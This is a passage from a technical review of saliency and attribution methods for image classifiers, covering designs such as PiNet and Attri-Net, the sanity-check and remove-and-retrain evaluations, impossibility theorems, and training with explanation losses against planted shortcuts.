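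The network wrongly classified one X-ray as showing a collapsed lung, and the map traced a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The design made this shortcut easy to see but didn't prevent the network from learning it.

### Maps drawn with the whole image in view

PiNet, from Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, also computes its score by adding up a map, but without dividing the image. An encoder reads the whole image, and a decoder turns the result into a coefficient π_i(x) for every pixel. The network then multiplies each coefficient by the pixel's value and adds up the products:

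y = a + b² Σ_i π_i(x) x_i

where a and b are learned constants. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication by x_i a "second look" at the image. In a simpler version, the network leaves it out and just adds up the coefficients.

Given the coefficients, the score is a weighted sum, so the map accounts for it exactly. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such an explanation aligned. They require the network to produce the explanation before the decision and to base the decision directly on it, through a simple operation on features that people can understand. By this definition, the attribute branch in the yellowthroat example isn't aligned, however accurate it is.

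But the coefficients come from a deep network that has seen the whole image. A PiNet could use the lake to recognise the duck and then place its large coefficients on the duck. The map would add up to the score and highlight the duck, even though the lake had determined the coefficients. In MedicalPatchNet, nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's contribution. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a network that highlights a cat but needs the litter box to do so. They propose running the network again on the highlighted pixels alone and penalising any change in the map.

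One PiNet experiment shows that alignment alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful map. The task was to detect triangles in artificial images of simple shapes. With a poorly chosen decoder, PiNet predicted accurately, but its maps looked random. The encoder had apparently computed the answer, and the decoder passed it on through an arbitrary pattern of coefficients with the right sum. With a more suitable decoder, the maps located the triangles without any masks in training, and providing masks for 25 of the 800 training images made the maps nearly perfect.

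Lobet and Chiaromonte report no loss of accuracy in this test. However, the task was easy, and they kept only networks that reached at least 98% on validation images, so the test could hardly have shown a loss. They didn't compare PiNet with an ordinary classifier on photographs. In a second test, on satellite images of floods, PiNet learned only from the total areas of water and land, while a comparison network learned from labels for every pixel. PiNet's water maps overlapped less with the human ones than the comparison network's did (an IoU of 0.256, against 0.332), as one would expect from its coarser labels, so the gap reflects the labels more than the design.

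Attri-Net, from Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), makes a map with a more specific meaning. For each disease c, a generator network draws the changes M_c(x) that would make X-ray x look free of that disease. A second network tries to tell the altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, which trains the generator to make realistic changes. Attri-Net then averages the map in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and computes the probability as

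p_c = σ( Σ_j w_j m_j )

where m_j is the average change in block j, w_j is a learned weight and σ is the sigmoid. If the patient is healthy, little has to change and the map is almost blank. The products w_j m_j add up to the score exactly, though the map that users see leaves out the negative ones.

Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net with a ResNet50 on three collections of chest X-rays. They also trained Attri-Net with the Energy loss, which penalises the share of the map outside a mask. Since few of the X-rays had masks, they made rough ones for the rest by combining the boxes or outlines from other patients with the same disease. The table gives the AUC.

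| X-rays | ResNet50 | Attri-Net | Attri-Net with rough masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.875 | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.773 |

Without masks, Attri-Net was about as accurate as the ResNet50 or better. The masks lowered its AUC on all three collections. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided network had been using irrelevant features that also helped on the test images.

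In a test for shortcuts, the text "CXR-ROOM1" was added to half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. Attri-Net learns an average map for each disease, and the text was clearly legible in the map for enlarged hearts. About 75% of the text's pixels had values in the top tenth of that map. Training with a mask that excluded the text reduced this to 0.2%.

The network now computes its score from a map that is almost blank where the text was, so it can't add up evidence there as before. But the generator still receives the whole X-ray. It could detect the text in the corner and draw larger changes over the heart in response, and the average map would be just as blank where the text was. Removing the text from test images and measuring how the predictions change would show whether they still depend on it, but Sun and colleagues report only the change in the map.

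## Do attribution maps show what the network uses?

MedicalPatchNet averages its map to get its score, so the map shows exactly what each patch contributed. Most heatmaps are computed afterwards for ordinary CNNs, which produce their scores without a map, so the heatmap may have little to do with the score. There is no correct map to compare it with, so researchers test whether it behaves as a faithful map should. The map should change when the network changes, and removing the highlighted pixels should change the score.

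### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it learned in training, so a map that explained the trained network should have looked very different. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

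The networks were an Inception v3 for ImageNet and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed either. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

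An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to attribution maps. For the duck photograph, it would neatly outline the bird, and people would probably find that convincing as an explanation.

Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's shape after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. When they kept the signs, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

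This pattern arises because both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its difference from the baseline. Suppose five pixels from a digit on a black background have the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the trained network's slopes are 0.2, −0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Random slopes of −0.3, 0.4, −0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0, 0, −0.7, 0.5 and 0. Without the signs, both maps show the digit. Chaszczewicz notes that people may well judge maps by eye in practice, in which case a difference that appears only in the numbers doesn't keep them from being misled.

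Whether even Grad-CAM passes depends on how the maps are compared. Its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation when measured by the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness. This may only mean that smooth, blurry maps resemble one another. Passing both tests also doesn't show that a map explains the network, since a map of random numbers that changed with the weights would pass too.

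### A reply about the choice of images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the failures may come from the images more than from the methods. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network responds to it, and a trained network should too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method is faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may have the same problem.

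Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and the network had to identify either the digit or the added shape. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They trained a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For the trained network, the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. For an untrained network, they highlighted both photographs. So on these tasks, Guided Backpropagation distinguished trained networks from untrained ones.

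Yona and Greenfeld's reply refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, but the practical warning still holds. On the ImageNet photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used, Guided Backpropagation's maps looked the same for trained and untrained networks, so a user with a similar photograph can't learn much about the network from such a map. The reply covers only the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation, leaves out the test with shuffled labels, and relies mostly on example maps that readers judge by eye. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass once the task is suitable.

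### Remove and retrain

Removing the highlighted pixels tests a map more directly, but accuracy also falls because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

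Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), avoids this by training new networks after each removal. They compute a map for every training and test image, then replace the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image's pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour. They train five networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure accuracy on the altered test images. Accuracy should fall sharply if the map identifies the important pixels.

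To check the benchmark, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

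Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to photographs of food and birds. The input gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector, and often did worse than random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Squaring those 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random on all three datasets. The researchers had no full explanation for this.

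The larger ROAR experiments did not include Grad-CAM. In a smaller ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods. Integrated gradients again did badly, even though it satisfies the axioms it was designed to meet.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not of the network that the map explains. For the network that uses the lake to recognise ducks, a faithful map highlights the lake. When the lake is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the duck itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant evidence has been removed, which is why they test the removal of different fractions of the pixels. A result no better than random is therefore a bad sign for a method,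 but it doesn't prove that its maps are unfaithful.

A good ROAR score doesn't prove that a map is faithful either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels where the label depends only on pixel 1. A map that always ranks pixel 1 highest gets the best possible score, even for a network that uses pixel 2. ROAR rewards a map for finding the pixels that contain information about the label, which may not be the pixels the network used.

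The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the network to choose the pixels, and retrained. Accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. A network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the head. This may partly explain the earlier results, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the methods that did badly removed more scattered pixels.

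Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several methods, which makes the highest values clump together. The blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the network.

### What the holes give away

The replacement value causes a separate problem. If every removed pixel becomes the same grey, the new network can detect the holes, and their shape may reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can classify the picture from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

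They divide the information that the altered image gives about the class into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask that marks the removed pixels. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask. I(C; M | x′) is whatever the mask could still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. With uniform grey holes, the altered image shows the mask, so this last term is zero and all of the mask's information gets into the result.

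The masks alone can contain a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills the holes so that they are hard to notice. It estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

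x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

Results in the older tests depended on the order of removal. This was a sign of trouble, because a method that ranks pixels well should do well whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. When removed pixels were replaced with grey, the rank correlation between the two orders across eight methods was −0.01, so a method's place in one ranking did not predict its place in the other. Filling in the removed pixels from their neighbours raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining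 nearly unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, up from 0.15 with grey. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Results from two orders of removal can agree on which maps are faithful and still be wrong. Like ROAR, ROAD also tends to give smooth maps better scores. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

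### How reliable are the scores?

ROAR gives one score to a whole method, but a doctor or an engineer usually has a single map and wants to know whether to trust it. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined scores that apply to individual maps. One of them removes pixels in order of attribution and averages the drop in the output, much like the deletion test. Another changes one pixel at a time, restores it, and then computes the correlation

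F = correlation between R_i and f(x) − f(x_i)

where R_i is the attribution of pixel i and x_i is the image with only that pixel changed. These can disagree for good reasons, since one of the duck's feet may matter only once the other has gone.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where a test is only useful if it gives consistent results. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agree:

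α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If α is 1, the methods rank in the same order on every image. If α is 0, the ranking on one image doesn't help predict the ranking on another. They also tested whether different scores give consistent results for the same maps, as the scores should if they all measure faithfulness.

Tomsett and colleagues scored maps from four attribution methods and an edge detector, using a CNN with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The scores varied widely between images and depended on details such as whether the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours. The different kinds of score also didn't seem to measure the same thing. They conclude that rankings of methods based on such scores can be untrustworthy. They tested only one network, but papers often choose details such as the replacement colour without giving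 a reason.

Axioms don't resolve this difficulty. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map with the same value at every pixel can satisfy several of the proposed axioms, including implementation invariance, without showing which pixels matter.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the replacement value can matter in a medical setting. The paper's classifier labels breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It is a transformer, so the results for particular methods may not apply to CNNs. But a transformer suits this experiment because it can leave a patch of the image out of its calculation completely, using attention masking. The paper compares attention masking with three replacement values: the lowest brightness in the scan, and a "black" and a "white" well outside the range of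 any test scan.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and four of the methods. Lower is better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
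| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, every method clearly beats the random order. With black patches, no method differs from the random order by more than 0.009, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. The black patches probably disrupt the network so much that their position hardly matters. That column alone would make the maps look useless.

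Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. It does, but the evidence is weak at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places by small margins and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The replacement has a much larger effect on the comparison with random removal.

HiResCAM's guarantee for some CNNs doesn't carry over here, because this transformer has further attention layers after the features that HiResCAM explains.

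The study also found that many comparisons between attention and gradient methods are unfair, because Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while an attention map is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of plain attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from being given the class to explain. The earlier comparison between Grad-CAM and the masks of the Attention Branch Network is unfair in the same way, because that network merges its class maps into one mask.

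On one scan with a malignant lesion, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although the methods' scores differed considerably. A radiologist who looked only at this scan would have had no reason to prefer one method. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the methods' rankings might change with a better classifier.

A CNN has no direct equivalent of attention masking, because a convolution needs a number at every position. Anyone who tests a CNN's map therefore has to choose a value to replace the removed pixels, and that choice affects how strange the altered images look.

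### The pixels that matter on a silicon wafer

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares CNNs and transformers on pictures of silicon wafers, where each pixel shows whether a chip passed or failed. The networks sort the failures into nine patterns, such as a ring or a scratch. The researchers set the top-ranked pixels to zero, the background value, and measured how far the network's confidence in its answer fell.

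| Network and map | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed | Top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Swin-Tiny is a transformer, but its results resemble those of the CNNs, so ViT-Tiny's results don't show that transformers in general are easier to explain than CNNs. The two transformers differ in explanation method as well as architecture. The researchers used Attention Rollout only for ViT-Tiny. This method multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output.

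To separate the two influences, they changed the method and kept the network the same. On ViT-Tiny, the deletion area was 0.22 with Attention Rollout and 0.49 with Grad-CAM, about the same as with a random order (0.48). They also applied RISE to all four networks, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high values to the regions that were visible when the class probability was high. Its deletion areas were between 0.09 and 0.13 for every network, so the CNNs did depend on particular pixels, and Grad-CAM did not find them. RISE has some advantage here because both it and the deletion test set pixels to zero.

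Grad-CAM's deletion areas on the CNNs were 0.49 and 0.54, against 0.50 and 0.51 for random orders. In the ResNet, it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect, and some maps were blank. This is probably partly because the maps are coarse. The pictures are only 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin-Tiny's last feature map has just four cells, while ViT-Tiny has a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests on other networks, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that it works on these.

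The result also depends on the replacement value. When the researchers blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero, the deletion area was 0.56 for the ResNet, 0.68 for the DenseNet, 0.69 for ViT-Tiny and 0.70 for Swin-Tiny, which moved ViT-Tiny from first place to third. The researchers suggest that a small cluster of failed chips remains recognisable to the network after blurring, which penalises a map that locates the cluster precisely.

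The comparison between methods also changed on photographs of manufactured objects, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.41 and RISE had 0.89. For ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout had the worst area of the four networks' usual methods (0.77), yet its maps overlapped best with the actual defects. The photograph results come from one training run per network, so they are weaker evidence than the wafer results, which come from three. The researchers conclude that a faithfulness score describes a particular combination of network, explanation method and replacement value. For a CNN user, the comparison with a random order is the most useful part of the audit, since it takes little work and would have immediately exposed the problem with the Grad-CAM maps of the wafers.

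### What an attribution can't settle

Better methods can't solve all of this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when a feature changes a little, such as whether the waterbird score rises, falls or stays the same as the water gets brighter.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

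A network f with a single feature x shows the difficulty. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, every complete method gives x the attribution f(1) − f(0).

| Output f(x) | Attribution of x | As x rises slightly above 1, the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 0.5 | Rises |
| x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75) | 0.5 | Falls |
| x − ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0.5 | Stays the same |
| x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | Falls |

An attribution of 0.5 can occur with all three kinds of behaviour, and an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that the output is independent of x. The attribution depends on the function over the whole range from 0 to 1, but the user asked only about values near 1.

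The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range that the user asks about, which is usually true of a black image. The set of possible networks must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Then, for any rule that a user applies to the attribution alone,

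specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When a rule judges whether the output reacts to a feature, its sensitivity is its lowest chance of detecting a reaction across all networks that have one. Its specificity is its lowest chance of correctly reporting no reaction across all networks that have none. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and no rule can score above 0.5 on one without scoring below 0.5 on the other.

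These are worst cases, and networks trained in practice might be easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, including some on CNNs trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They tested whether attributions could show if brightening a pixel raises the output, and if the output is sensitive to the pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. Single pixels are a hard test, since people rarely read a heatmap one pixel at a time, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

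The theorem leaves several things possible. The input gradient answers the question correctly when the change is small enough. Every common method works if the model is linear. A user can also skip the attribution and run the network repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials detect a change larger than ε within a range δ with a probability of at least

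1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five trials together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detection requires about 20,000 runs.

The theorem doesn't make integrated gradients wrong, but it is a mistake to read a pixel's share of the rise from the baseline as a prediction of what would happen if the pixel changed. Grad-CAM and occlusion fall outside the theorem because their values don't generally add up to that rise, but no comparable guarantee shows that they answer the question.

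*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Ducks and water usually appear together, for example, so two equally accurate networks may depend on them to different degrees. A ranking that puts the duck first for both networks can be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that leaves the two features tied is incomplete. The proof, which its author checked in the proof language Lean, requires only that such equally good models exist, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. A ranking can still be faithful to one particular network, but it may change when someone trains the network again.

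### Reading a map that passes

Suppose a Grad-CAM map of the duck photograph highlights the lake, and the map changes when the user randomises the network's weights. Suppose also that removing the highlighted region lowers the waterbird score much more than removing random regions of the same size and shape, whether the user fills the hole with grey or with values based on neighbouring pixels. The user can then reasonably infer that this network's score for this photograph depends on something in the highlighted region.

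The map doesn't show whether the network is using the colour of the water, the ripples or a reflection of the duck. It also doesn't show that the rest of the photograph is irrelevant, because the network may use other evidence there if the lake is missing. And scores vary so much between images that a good score on this photograph is little evidence of a good score on the next.

To test whether the network depends on the lake, the user can cut out the duck, paste it onto several photographs of grass and run the network again. Pasting the duck onto other lakes as well tests whether the pasting itself lowers the score. If the score stays high on the lakes but drops sharply on the grass, the network depends on the water.

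## Does training on explanations change what the network relies on?

Pasting a duck onto grass also tests a network trained with an explanation loss. If the training worked as Ross and colleagues intended, the attribution map should highlight the duck, and the waterbird score should hardly fall when grass replaces the lake. But because the loss measures only the map, training can reduce the loss either by making the network use the duck or by changing the map while the network still uses the lake.

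### Clothes on photographs, with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues built their dataset to tell these outcomes apart. They pasted grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from Fashion-MNIST onto small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, added one of their three shortcuts (a corner square, a class-related background or a tint), and trained networks to name the pasted item. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. The main test used 5,000 images with random shortcuts. With ten classes, a random shortcut matches the correct class only 10% of the time, so a network that depends on it does badly on this test.

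The networks were a ResNet18, trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT). Dembinsky and colleagues added one of four objectives to the classification loss:

- Sufficiency trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the object, with the average colour everywhere else.
- Uncertainty trains it to give all classes the same probability when something covers the object.
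- Invariance penalises the share of attribution outside the object, like the Energy loss of Rao and colleagues.
- Alignment rewards similarity between the map and the object's mask, so the map should fill the object.

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to alter the training images, without using the map. Invariance and alignment are explanation losses. Dembinsky and colleagues applied these losses to the input gradient and evaluated every network in four ways.

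| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy on images with random shortcuts |
| Reliance | Accuracy with only the object visible, minus accuracy with only the shortcut visible |
| Plausibility | Share of attribution inside the object, for six kinds of map |
| Faithfulness | How much sooner the answer changes when the highest-ranked pixels disappear first than when the lowest-ranked do |

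The networks learned the shortcuts when trained on class labels alone. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on those with random shortcuts. The corner square had the strongest effect. Even when the square matched the class only half the time, the ResNet18 classified better from the square alone than from the object alone.

### Better networks or better maps

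Sufficiency improved the networks most. It raised average accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points, and the networks relied more on the object. The gains were clearest for corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the object removes both. Sufficiency helped less against a tint, which also colours the object and so remains when the object is isolated.

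Invariance and alignment improved the maps more than the accuracy. They raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 points on average, but average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the results use the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the images with random shortcuts. Uncertainty rarely helped, since it often made the network worse at recognising both the object and the shortcut. The separate gains didn't add up when all four objectives were used together.

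The share of attribution inside the object rose mainly in maps from the input gradient, which the penalties had targeted, and from the related methods SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, in maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Those methods hide parts of the image, so they should have shown a clear shift if the network had come to depend on the object. The penalties therefore seem to have changed the network's gradients more than what it relies on.

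No objective reliably made the maps more faithful. Invariance and alignment sometimes improved the faithfulness of the ResNet18's gradient maps, while sufficiency often reduced faithfulness. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, sufficiency increased both accuracy and reliance on the object, but all six kinds of map became less faithful by this measure. The ViT started out more accurate and had less room to improve. Its results led to the same conclusions, although its faithfulness scores rose more often.

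### Why a faithful map can score worse after the correction

The faithfulness measure is the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS):

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of removal steps. M_i is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps that remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and 0 otherwise. L_i is the same for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. The cubed factor gives most of the weight to the early steps.

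Suppose an image is divided into quarters, and a network relies entirely on a coloured square in one of them. After the correction, the network relies on a shirt that spans two quarters, and it can recognise the shirt from either half. Its maps are perfectly faithful both before and after the correction. In the table, 1 means the network keeps its answer and 0 means it changes it.

| Quarters removed | Weight | Square, highest first | Square, lowest first | Shirt, highest first | Shirt, lowest first |
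|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DDS is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55 for the first network and 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55 for the second. The second network relies on better evidence and its map is equally faithful, but it scores much lower because that evidence is spread out and partly redundant.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another cause, in which the map does become less faithful. Training may change the map more than it changes the network. Suppose the square accounts for 90% of the network's reliance and 90% of the attribution before training, but 40% of the reliance and only 10% of the attribution afterward. The network and the map have both improved, but the map now understates the square's influence by 30 percentage points. The researchers think this happened when they combined all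 four objectives on images with a 95% reliable square, where accuracy, reliance and plausibility improved but the DDS fell. The DDS alone can't distinguish this from the harmless case with the shirt.

They acknowledge that planted shortcuts are simpler than real ones, that they penalised only the input gradient, and that they may have underestimated the combination of the four objectives by not tuning them jointly. They also question whether removing pixels measures the right kind of faithfulness for networks trained this way. They still expect explanation losses to be useful when the mask has a sound causal basis.

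### How a penalty can miss the background

A network can satisfy a penalty on the input gradient and still use the background, because the penalty checks the slope only at the training images. Let x be 1 for water and −1 for land, and suppose the network adds the following term to the waterbird score:

b(x) = 4 ReLU(x + 0.5) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2

The term is 2 on water and −2 on land, so moving a duck from a lake to a lawn lowers the score by 4. But the term changes only between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and every training image lies outside that range. The slope at each training image is zero, so the map is blank over the background and the penalty is zero.

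Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make a similar argument about deep networks, where a tiny change to the image can greatly change the gradient. Their method, R4, penalises the steepest slope near the image:

L_exp = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, so the search changes only the irrelevant pixels. In the example, a search with ε = 0.6 starts at x = 1 and gets close to x = 0.4, where the slope is 4. The network can no longer hide its use of the background in this way. For a real network, finding the true maximum would take far too long. Ghitu and colleagues therefore approximate it by random sampling, by following gradients, or by calculating an upper limit on how much the slopes can change.

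In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that penalties on local maps work only if training also makes the whole network very smooth, which reduces performance. Instead of penalizing the map, they propose training the network to keep its prediction the same when irrelevant pixels change.

Ghitu and colleagues compared these methods by their accuracy on the group of test images that the network classified least accurately. This accuracy is usually low when the network depends on a shortcut.

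| Images | Labels only | Penalty of Ross and colleagues | Method of Heo and colleagues | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with planted shortcuts | 22.4% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with planted shortcuts | 48.4% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 78.1% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 72.4% | 82.3% |

Even the original penalty improved performance on the worst group in all four datasets, so training on a map can change what a network relies on. But on skin lesions, it lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this drop to the penalty making the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to its surroundings. The results for R4 somewhat overstate its performance because the best version differs between datasets, and accuracy on plants varied a lot between training runs for several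 methods.

### X-rays from two hospitals

Masks work best against shortcuts that have a definite location. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) begins with such a task, in which the network had to classify images by whether they contained one or two crosses. In the training images, the position of a small box in the bottom left or bottom right corner indicated the answer, but in the test images the positions were swapped. An ordinary ResNet-18 learned to rely on the box and had a test AUC of about 0, which means it ranked almost every pair of test images from different classes in the wrong order.

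They tried five ways of using masks drawn around the crosses:

- the penalty of Ross and colleagues;
- GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask;
- ActDiff, which makes a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and trains the network to compute similar features for both;
- an adversarial version, which trains the network until a second network can't tell the features of the original from those of the copy;
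- training on the shuffled copies alone.

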